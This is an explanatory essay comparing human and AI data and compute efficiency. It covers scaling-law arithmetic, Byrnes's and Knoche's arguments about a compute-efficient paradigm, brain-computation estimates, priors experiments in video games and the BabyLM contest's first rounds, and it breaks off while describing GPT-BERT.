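# Human-scale data efficiency benchmarks as early signals of a compute-efficient AI paradigm

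## What data efficiency and compute efficiency mean, and why people watch them

In machine learning, data efficiency (also called sample efficiency) is how little training data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how little computation it needs to reach that level. People are far more data-efficient than current AI systems. Flapping Airplanes, a startup that has raised $180 million to work on this gap, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*.

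Several benchmarks, or standard tests, now measure parts of this difference. BabyLM is a contest in training language models on about as many words as a child hears. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves an AI system makes in a game it has never seen. AI developers have a practical reason to follow such results, because they are running short of text. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, web data grows by about 3% each year, while the computation used for training grows fourfold.

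Other people watch because they suspect that the current paradigm, in which developers train large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and then refine them with reinforcement learning, is wasteful, and that somebody will find one that needs much less compute. An unusually good score on one of these tests might be an early sign of such a paradigm.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, it processes text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability.

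The usual measure of success is the loss, the average of how badly the true next token surprised the model. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Validation loss is this same number measured on text that the model did not train on, and lower is better. A validation loss of 3.57 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 36, as a geometric average. At 3.32 the probability is about 1 in 28, so small differences in loss matter more than they seem to.

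An epoch is one pass through the training text. Extra epochs help for a while, but then the model starts to overfit, meaning that it memorises the text and its validation loss rises again. Kim and colleagues saw this with a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens of web text.

Researchers count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token read, and producing a token afterwards takes about 2 per parameter. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a set of training runs, that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. With the text fixed at 200 million tokens and overfitting held in check, Kim and colleagues fitted

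$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The 3.43 is a floor: on this fit, no model gets below it with that text and that recipe, however large it grows. (The fit rests on four model sizes, so the floor is an extrapolation.)

Two other techniques are common in work on scarce data. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the output of another model or an ensemble. In the same experiments, the best single model of 300 million parameters reached a loss of 3.57, and an ensemble of eight such models reached 3.32. A student the size of a single member, trained on the original text plus text generated by the ensemble, reached 3.36. The student kept most of the ensemble's improvement and needed an eighth of the compute to run.

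### Four quantities that people run together

Claims about "efficiency" can refer to any of four things, and a system can be frugal with one while it squanders another.

Training data is the amount of distinct material a system learns from, so rereading a book adds nothing to it. Training computation is the FLOP used for learning, which increases with each rereading. Experience on the test task is what the system sees or tries during the test, such as worked examples, moves and failed attempts. Inference computation is what the finished system uses to produce each answer.

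Learning to drive shows why the third needs its own entry. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in his 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Those 20 hours are experience on the task, while the previous 16 years of seeing and moving are training data. A comparison with a self-driving car is wrong if it counts task experience for the human but training data for the car.

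The line between data and computation can also be hard to draw. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* discussed AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. Even if AlphaZero had needed an outside simulator for only 100 of those games, to learn the rules, and could have simulated the rest internally, the commenter would still want to know about the 40 million. That seems right, and counting data and computation separately resolves most of the disagreement. In this hypothetical case, AlphaZero would have used 100 games of data and a very large amount of computation.

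Falling prices also reflect a mixture of causes. Nanochat, a small open model, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of computing, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, offers a rough breakdown of that 600-fold fall: perhaps 6 times from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning to the machine and 8 from better text. He didn't check the numbers closely, but if they are anywhere near right, better learning algorithms account for only a small part of the gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as using less training computation to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or better data, which is broad enough to include both the tuning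 and the better text.

### The data-efficiency multiplier

A new recipe's data-efficiency multiplier is $D'/D$, where $D$ is the number of tokens it needs to reach some loss and $D'$ is the number a standard recipe would need to match it. If the new recipe needs 100 million tokens and the standard recipe needs 1 billion, the multiplier is 10.

Nothing in that ratio mentions computation. Here is the same example with invented but plausible settings filled in, using the rules of thumb for FLOP:

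| | Standard recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct tokens | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Epochs | 1 | 16 |
| Models | one, 50 million parameters | five, 300 million parameters each |
| Training computation | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Running cost per token | 10⁸ FLOP | 3 × 10⁹ FLOP |

The new recipe is 10 times as data-efficient, but it takes 48 times as much computation to train and 30 times as much to run, although distillation could remove much of the extra computation needed to run it. That tradeoff is worthwhile for somebody who has plenty of chips and little text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes two opposite limits, one where data is unlimited and computation is the bottleneck, and one where data is fixed and computation is unlimited. Real pretraining now falls between them.

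The multiplier also depends on which recipe is chosen as the standard. The best recipe that Kim and colleagues found has a multiplier of 5.17 against ordinary practice, but only a little over 2 against a version of ordinary practice with better protection from overfitting. The 5.17 is the limit for an infinite ensemble of infinitely large models. The largest ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reached 3.75.

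### Byrnes's case for a cheaper kind of AI

In 2025 Byrnes set out the view that explains much of the interest in these tests. His argument starts with the brain, whose learning algorithm has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes that must also specify the rest of the body. People with brains of that same, unmodified design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. He concludes that an algorithm this powerful exists, though nobody has yet worked out how to write it down. He thinks the answer lies mostly in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he takes to be a fairly uniform learning system that starts out nearly blank.

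Byrnes argues that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm. In his view, they get most of their power from imitating human text, and developers make up for what is missing with ever more computation and engineering. He expects that language models will never found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without an outside intelligence steering them, as people can. This premise is the most open to challenge, because Byrnes presents it as a belief and doesn't argue for it. He expects the algorithm that replaces language models to arrive suddenly, with little research between looking irrelevant and surpassing people.

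It would also need little computing power. He guesses that human-level AI running at human speed will need something like one consumer gaming graphics card (GPU), for both training and running, and 1,000 times less training computation than developers were using for language models in 2022.

Byrnes explains the arithmetic behind the graphics card in an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). There, "human-level" means able to do science as well as John von Neumann, and the estimate applies after engineers have had about three years to refine the method. The brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second. At 1 FLOP per signal, that is at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, performs 8.3 × 10¹³. Byrnes gave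 a 75% probability that one such card would be enough.

He thinks the true requirement is much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because engineers would implement the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating the neurons that implement it. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. The analogy is fair, but he admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100, which matters a lot for training. Twenty years of learning at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take the card about 24 years. Training on one card in months is possible only if learning requires far less compute than this estimate for the brain.

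Byrnes's estimate has other weaknesses. Joe Carlsmith's report on brain computation, from which Byrnes took his method, allowed up to 100 FLOP per signal and ten times as many signals, so Byrnes's figure is at the low end of a range that spans several orders of magnitude. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information. He raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised some 9,000 books. That is more than the card's memory holds, but he kept his 75%. One commenter objected that the card reaches its rated speed only on dense blocks of multiplication, whereas the brain's connections are sparse, and that moving the numbers in and out of memory would take about 100 cards. Jacob Cannell estimated that training would take around 1,000. Byrnes himself worries most that researchers will miss some principle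 the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

These objections weaken the claim about a single graphics card more than the thesis. Even a thousand gaming cards would be a small cluster compared with the data centres that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. But if the brute-force worry comes true, the first human-level system could be enormously expensive even though a cheap one is possible.

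### The expectation that current methods will get there

Many researchers expect no such break. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* assumes that scale will keep driving progress until AI systems match people at AI research, and that software will then improve faster, so nobody has to discover an efficient learner first.

The economics support it. Patel, who is struck by how much data the models consume, concedes that inefficient training can be profitable because a developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, which is impossible with a human apprentice. For jobs that require thinking too unfamiliar to train for in advance, the labs plan to automate AI research and have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. The two expectations therefore overlap more than their supporters tend to admit, because language models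 could invent a new, compute-efficient paradigm. Byrnes doubts this and thinks language models will be ordinary research tools.

Could bigger models simply close the gap? Patel argues that they can't, and the argument is short enough to check. The widely used "Chinchilla" scaling law of 2022 has separate terms for parameters $N$ and data $D$:

$$\mathcal{L} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

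If a model that splits its compute optimally between size and data is made infinitely large, the middle term of the loss formula vanishes, and the data can shrink until the last term has grown by the same amount. This cuts the data needed by a factor of $(1+\beta/\alpha)^{1/\beta}$, or about 8.5 with the published exponents of $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Patel puts it at roughly 10. That is far below the human advantage, and he concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

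The calculation holds for one recipe, and better recipes exist. But Kim and colleagues compared three recipes and fitted a data exponent of 0.23 or 0.24 for each, so the gains they measured shift the curve without making it noticeably steeper. If those fits are right, a fivefold saving at 200 million tokens stays about fivefold at larger scales rather than growing to a thousandfold.

One estimate is that the compute efficiency of training rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the main innovations in small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. Byrnes takes results like this to mean that researchers quickly get close to the limits of any one approach, so large gains have to come from changing the approach. He grants that the history of language models is weak evidence about whatever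 might replace them.

The learner he has in mind would need little data and little computation. BabyLM limits data and ARC-AGI-3 counts moves, so a system could do well on either while using a lot of computation, as the recipe with the multiplier of 10 does. It is therefore unclear whether a good score on an efficiency test shows that such a paradigm is near.

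## How much data and computation a human learns from

A frontier model trains on tens of thousands to a few million times more words than a person hears and reads while growing up. It also seems to use more computation than a growing brain, probably closer to a thousand times more, but nobody can estimate this with much confidence.

### Counting words

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) states that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, and that language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Samuel Knoche's 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, cites an estimate that children under four hear a few million adult words a year. At that rate, a child hears tens of millions of words by age 12, so 100 million is a generous rounding.

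Patel follows people to adulthood and counts what they read as well. He assumes 2,000 words an hour and gets roughly 200 million tokens. The arithmetic holds up: 18 years at 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words. (A token is usually a little shorter than a word, so the true total on his assumption is somewhat higher.)

He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which makes the difference from human intake "close to a million fold". The lower part of his range is better documented. Knoche lists open models trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 to 200,000 times a person's intake. Warstadt and colleagues' smaller ratio is consistent with the smaller training sets of earlier models.

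None of these ratios is a data-efficiency multiplier as defined above, because the two learners don't end up with the same abilities. People generalise more reliably than models. But even GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text better than people do, as the pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, and today's models know far more facts than any one person. Some of those trillions of tokens therefore give models a breadth of knowledge that no human has, and it's hard to say how many.

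### Counting computation

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the usual starting point for estimates of the brain's computation. It estimates how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any task the brain can, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts for the estimate.

His main method is to count the signals between neurons, an approach Byrnes later borrowed. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), assumes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second and 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He separately allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for what each of the 10¹¹ neurons does with its inputs, which gives the same range. He expects this range to cover learning too, though he calls learning a significant source of uncertainty.

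Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough. Eighteen years last about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain running at that rate from birth to adulthood performs

$$10^{15} \times 5.7 \times 10^{8} \approx 6 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a model that xAI released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| | A person by age 18 | A frontier model | Ratio |
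|---|---|---|---|
| Language, published training sets | 2 × 10⁸ tokens | 1.5 to 4 × 10¹³ tokens | 75,000 to 200,000 |
| Language, Patel's range | 2 × 10⁸ tokens | 10¹³ to several times 10¹⁴ tokens | 50,000 to over 1 million |
| Computation, central estimate | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 900 |
| Computation, Carlsmith's range | 6 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 9 to 90,000 |

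On central estimates, the data gap is two or three orders of magnitude wider than the computation gap, so people use more computation per token than models do. For a person, 6 × 10²³ FLOP over 200 million tokens is 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per token, whereas a model that used Grok 4's computation on 40 trillion tokens would use about 10¹³. The comparison is rough because much of the brain's work has nothing to do with language. Still, it suggests that a person resembles the 10-times recipe in the table above, which saved data by computing more on each token, more than a learner that needs little computation.

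The word counts are probably right to within a factor of ten or so, but the computation figures are much less certain. Carlsmith's range alone covers four orders of magnitude, and other methods widen it. Scaling up from artificial networks that imitate the retina gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the whole brain, although an older and cruder retina estimate gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵. Carlsmith gives a chance of up to 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second. In that case, a childhood would need over 1,000 times more computation than training Grok 4, instead of less.

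However, he finds the arguments for low numbers stronger, because neurons are noisy and redundant and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. He also stresses that he estimated an amount that is enough, and that a smaller amount may also work.

The figures for AI models are uncertain too. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that developers often keep the exact amounts secret. Epoch AI estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP from a remark that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and calls its figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 speculative. The Grok 4 figure is also over a year old. Epoch AI finds that frontier training computation grows about fivefold a year. If that has continued, the largest run is now closer to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the central ratio is over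 4,000.

### Sensory input

Words are a small part of what reaches a child's brain. In 2024, Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 57 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. He assumed 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second for 16,000 waking hours.

Knoche thinks LeCun's estimate is too high and recalculates it. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre, one eighth of LeCun's rate, and the two eyes see mostly the same scene. With those corrections and 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds, a 12-year-old has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits of visual signal. A frontier text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of real information per token, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. The child has still received 15 times as much, so if this is the right way to count,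 humans do not learn from less data than frontier models.

Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, counting all the senses, which is hundreds of times less than a frontier model is trained on. Knoche's figure for the visual signal alone, converted at 4 bits per token, would be 600 trillion. The two disagree by a factor of at least several thousand, mostly over how much of what the eye sends is new information. Gwern argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that the raw rate is meaningless because the input is so repetitive. Somebody staring at a screen keeps receiving nearly the same picture, and researchers can usually reduce an image to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. One new image a second at 300 tokens each, over the same 2 × 10⁸ seconds, comes to 60 billion tokens, so Patel's range is plausible if vision compresses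 that well.

People born blind, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent as everyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Patel, Gwern and Byrnes all make this point, which doesn't depend on the exchange rate. Byrnes thinks vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, though he says he didn't double-check this. On that estimate, a person born blind grows up on less than 1% of the usual amount. If the quantity of sensory data made people intelligent, blindness should severely impair general intelligence.

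This argument is a good one against counting bits, but it doesn't show that people could learn from words alone. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears events in order. Knoche guesses that the other senses might together carry as much information as sight, which would leave a blind child with about half of the data. Nobody has measured how much data a child needs, and even a deafblind child who learns through touch gets far more than text.

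Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far less language than his figure of 200 million tokens. He doesn't give a count, and signing is also language input, so this argument is weaker than the one from blindness.

Byrnes also asks that anyone who counts a child's visual input count the images that frontier models train on alongside text. According to Gwern, training on several kinds of input at once has helped AI models but hasn't changed their scaling laws much. That counts against the idea that models need only vision to learn as efficiently as humans.

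### Evolution

Another common objection is that evolution served as pretraining for humans. A newborn inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection, whereas a language model starts from random weights.

Patel answers that the genome is too small. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, with only 1 to 2% coding for proteins, whereas frontier models take up terabytes. The genome's true capacity is only 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its 3 billion base pairs is one of four letters and so carries 2 bits. That is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. Evolution therefore cannot have passed on the brain's connections one by one, as a file of weights stores a trained network.

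Evolution could have passed on something shorter but still very valuable. Patel suggests that it found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which determine what the brain treats as an error or a reward. He credits the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone with the view that the loss functions were the more important find. Curiosity is a likely example of a built-in reward. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that ordinary learning programs hardly ever find them by chance. Agent57, a DeepMind program that generates its own reward for reaching new situations, beat the standard human score on this and all 56 other games in its test set, though it needed far more play than a person does.

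So the genome is too small to hold inherited knowledge in bulk, but it could still encode strong priors. A few lines of code can specify a reward for novelty, which may save a learner an enormous amount of experience. Knoche's concern is the difficulty of finding such priors. Evolution tested each candidate design through the lives and deaths of animals, and AI developers would need some substitute, such as hand design or an automated search. The human total of 6 × 10²³ FLOP above excludes evolution's computation, which should be added if evolution counts as training.

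Patel also replies that if trillions of tokens of pretraining only bring a model level with a newborn, or even with an educated adult, the model should then need little training to learn new skills, as people do. But AI developers hire hundreds of specialists to write examples and marking schemes for skills as narrow as producing polished Word files. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

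By contrast, Knoche notes that a trained model can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after one example, or unfamiliar software when given its documentation. Models pick up small things quickly within a conversation, but developers still need a great deal of data to teach them a lasting, reliable skill.

### Earlier learning

Patel claims that people learn to drive from three or four orders of magnitude less data than self-driving cars, even if a teenage driver's previous 16 years count as training data. His claim is roughly right for Tesla and doubtful for Waymo. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Knoche reports that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which at 30 miles an hour is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's total. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million autonomous miles are only about 70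 times that total, although the company also trains on billions of simulated miles. Both companies' figures count miles driven, which aren't the same as miles used for training.

Knoche suspects that the onboard computer explains much of this. Tesla's current one has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters, while the brain has around 150 trillion synapses. Larger models need less data, but Patel calculates that with current methods, increasing model size can reduce the data needed by at most a factor of about ten.

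In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much earlier learning helps people play a new video game. They built a small platform game in which the player has to collect a key and reach a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then redrew the game to remove familiar clues while keeping the layout, rules and shortest route the same. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them only to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as possible.

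| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects took on misleading appearances, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space was disguised, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
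| Plain blocks hid among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these clues disappeared together | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the normal game, nearly everybody fetched the key before going to the door. Once plain blocks replaced the objects, players no longer knew what the game was about, and only 42 of 120 fetched the key first. Losing the knowledge of what a key is for hurt players less than losing very general expectations. The most damaging single changes removed the expectations that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things which look alike behave alike.

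Players wandered almost at random when every visual clue was gone. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average is probably too low, because it leaves out people who quit and the game had a 30-minute limit.

The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller version. People finished this version in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when the objects were redrawn to hide their meaning. The program needed about 4 million in both cases. In further tests, only removing visual similarity slowed the program down, nearly doubling the steps it needed. The researchers attribute this to its image-processing network, which was designed with a built-in prior that the same pattern means the same thing anywhere on the screen.

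Priors matter, but in this experiment they explain only part of the gap. Losing the visual clues made people about 11 times slower. At the pace of the small game, 20 minutes is about 60,000 key presses, still about 65 times fewer than the program needed for an easier game. The rest of the gap could come from a better way of learning or from priors that the players kept, such as knowing that things fall down, that the left arrow means left and that games have goals. The researchers themselves struggled badly when they also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

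Adding priors to a machine can make it learn faster. A commenter on Knoche's essay pointed to a system with built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals that learned Atari-style games almost as fast as people. Another commenter pointed out that it wasn't a deep-learning system, but it still suggests that an ordinary learning method can look very efficient when it starts with the right priors.

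Priors can also mislead. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, 30 players saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her. A program making random moves collected almost four times as much reward, because the designers had hidden rewards in the empty space.

### Whether closing the gap takes more computation

Knoche concludes that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that familiar techniques could close most of the rest. Those techniques usually reduce the data needed by using more computation. If he is right, progress in data efficiency is not a sign of compute-efficient AI, and may even be a sign that AI is using more computation.

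His main example is model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict what its actions will do and then practises inside its own predictions. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, predicts where several possible moves would lead and reanalyses its old games as it improves. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It did badly in games that call for long exploration, scoring 100 in Private Eye, where people score about 70,000. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft entirely from 2,500 hours of recorded play. Each of these programs does much more calculation per hour of real experience than one that learns only from that experience.

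The rule has exceptions, including one from Knoche himself. Researchers trained a language model on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns generated by simple rules before training it on ordinary text. The model then learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one starting from scratch, which saved both data and computation. Knoche expects such savings to run out. He estimates that training a human-level system will take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best consumer graphics card can supply, though he is much less sure about the computation needed to run one.

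Byrnes, whose thesis about a much more compute-efficient paradigm Knoche had criticized, replied in the comments. He agreed that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with Waymo's training data is unfair, but said his own argument was that nobody can take an existing general-purpose learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours in a real car, and get a competent driver. He said that anyone who could do this would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla are doing. In his view, the brain learns better than existing algorithms even when both get the same data.

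Byrnes also objected to counting replay as a step toward human efficiency. A person who goes over yesterday's events is mostly not paying attention to anything new, so in people replay takes the place of fresh experience. He therefore considers tricks that reuse the same data many times irrelevant to how people learn. Another reader asked whether the brain might run huge numbers of fast, unconscious simulations, which Byrnes found implausible.

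Knoche agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for learning a model of the world that carries over to new tasks, but doesn't expect them to be very exotic. He gives about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with perhaps two years of varied driving experience, could drive as well as a person. The enlarged model would need over 1,000 times more memory than Tesla's onboard computer has. He still expects human-like learning to take more computation in some form, but says he may lack the imagination to see the alternative.

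Byrnes's most important reply is that he expects AI to need little computation mainly because of his estimate of how much the brain computes, not because of data efficiency. Explaining away the data gap would therefore leave that expectation mostly intact. Carlsmith's numbers bear on it more directly. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain's 18 years of computation would take Byrnes's gaming card about 220 years, and finishing in three months would take almost 900 cards, close to Knoche's factor of 1,000. At 10¹³, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, one card would need a little over two years.

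## BabyLM: training language models on a child's quantity of words

The BabyLM contest began in 2023, and its fourth annual round is under way. The best entries judge English grammar almost as well as people, but they encode little knowledge of the world. The best scores on tests that stayed the same have risen by only a few points since the first round.

### The text and the limits

The contest has two main tracks. Strict allows 100 million words of training text, a generous estimate of what a child hears by the age of 12. Strict-Small allows 10 million, which a child hears in the first two to five years. In the first two rounds, entrants could train a model on the same text as many times as they liked.

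More than half of the corpus the organisers supplied for the first round was transcribed or scripted speech, but only about 5% was adults talking to young children, because Warstadt and colleagues had fewer than 10 million transcribed words of such speech. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) describes a revised corpus with far more child-directed speech.

| Source | Words in 2023 | Words in 2024 and 2025 |
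|---|---|---|
| Speech to and around young children | 4 million | 29 million |
| Children's books and stories | 9 million | 26 million |
| Other books | 9 million | none |
| Film and television subtitles | 31 million | 20 million |
| Subtitles of educational videos | 10 million | none |
| Wikipedia | 10 million | none |
| Wikipedia in simple English | 15 million | 15 million |
| Other recorded conversation | 9 million | 9 million |

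Since 2024, entrants have also been free to assemble their own text within the word limit.

### The tests

The main grammar test is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ as little as possible, one grammatical and one not. This pair is invented, but it has the same form:

- The keys to the old cabinet are on the table.
- The keys to the old cabinet is on the table.

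The scoring program adds up the log probabilities the model gives to each token in turn, without averaging them as the loss does. The model gets the item right if the grammatical sentence has the higher total, and is never asked which sentence is correct. Here the first six words are the same in both sentences, so their probabilities cancel out. If it gives "are" a probability of 0.05 and "is" 0.03, and the ending is equally likely after either verb, the model passes. A model that had only learned which words often appear next to each other would probably fail, because "cabinet is" is more common than "cabinet are". Guessing scores 50%, and people score about 88.6%.

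Some models read a sentence in both directions, so they don't predict a next token. For these, the program hides each word in turn and adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the hidden words.

The evaluation also draws on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older collections of language-understanding tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The organisers' small models did no better than chance when only prompted with these tasks. Entrants therefore fine-tune their models, training them further on labelled examples of each task. These examples don't count towards the word limit.

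In the first two rounds, the organisers also removed every test item containing a word that was too rare in the training text. This is fair to small models, but it hides much of what a model gains from training on more text.

### 2023: a better transformer and hundreds of rereadings

The first round drew 31 papers and 162 models. ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both main tracks. It is a small variation on LTG-BERT, which Samuel and others had designed for small collections of text.

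LTG-BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, in which each position in a text gathers information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. Like Google's BERT, it learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. It combines four known refinements. Extra normalisation steps keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range. Gates in each layer let one part of the calculation scale another up or down. Attention handles a word's identity and its position separately. Scaled starting weights make training more stable. ELC-BERT builds on LTG-BERT by feeding each layer a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers, whereas an ordinary transformer passes on only the latest result.

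The striking result was the comparison with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. The scores below are percentages, except for MSGS, which is a correlation multiplied by 100.

| | ELC-BERT, Strict | Llama 2 70B | Best organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 85 | 84 | 75 |
| BLiMP supplement (questions and dialogue) | 77 | 75 | 68 |
| GLUE tasks | 78 | 84 | 70 |
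| MSGS | 47 | 26 | 13 |
| Weighted total | 74 | 71 | 60 |

ELC-BERT scored higher overall than Llama 2 after training on about 20,000 times less text. Its lead comes entirely from MSGS, which tests what kind of rule a model prefers. In one MSGS task, every training sentence that contains the word "the" also contains an adjective, so either feature could explain the labels. The test sentences separate the two features, and a model scores well if it learned the grammatical one, the presence of an adjective. ELC-BERT scored 21 points higher on MSGS, which counts for 20% of the total, so MSGS contributes 4.2 points to an overall lead of 3. Llama 2 was ahead on the remaining tests combined, even though on GLUE it saw only a few examples in its prompt while the small models trained on the tasks.

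The 20,000 is also not a data-efficiency multiplier, because Llama 2 had probably reached 84% on BLiMP long before its training ended. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, scored 87% after training on far less text.

ELC-BERT used little text but a lot of computation. It went through its corpus more than 450 times in the Strict track, about 44 billion words in total, and more than 2,000 times in Strict-Small. Warstadt and colleagues note that it processed about as many training samples as the original BERT, from a corpus 3% as large. They point out that no child hears the same sentence hundreds of times, and that such long training excludes the groups with small budgets that the contest was meant to include.

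The most popular idea in 2023 was curriculum learning, which means showing the model easy text before hard text. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried it. They sorted sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how hard they were for another model to predict, and some gradually enlarged the vocabulary. Most found no consistent improvement. Martinez and colleagues tested a range of curricula against careful controls and won an award for showing that none brought a widespread gain.

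The winner of a third track, Loose, which also allowed data other than language, was a partial exception. It created new training samples by joining chunks of text from different contexts, repeating this 40 times, and this worked better than training on the same samples 40 times. Varied repetition seems to help more than exact repetition for the same amount of computation.

### 2024: two training objectives in one model

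Charpentier and Samuel won both text tracks again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which combines the two usual ways of training a language model. A GPT-style model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so it learns from every token but can't use the text that follows. A BERT-style model predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides, but learns only from those tokens.

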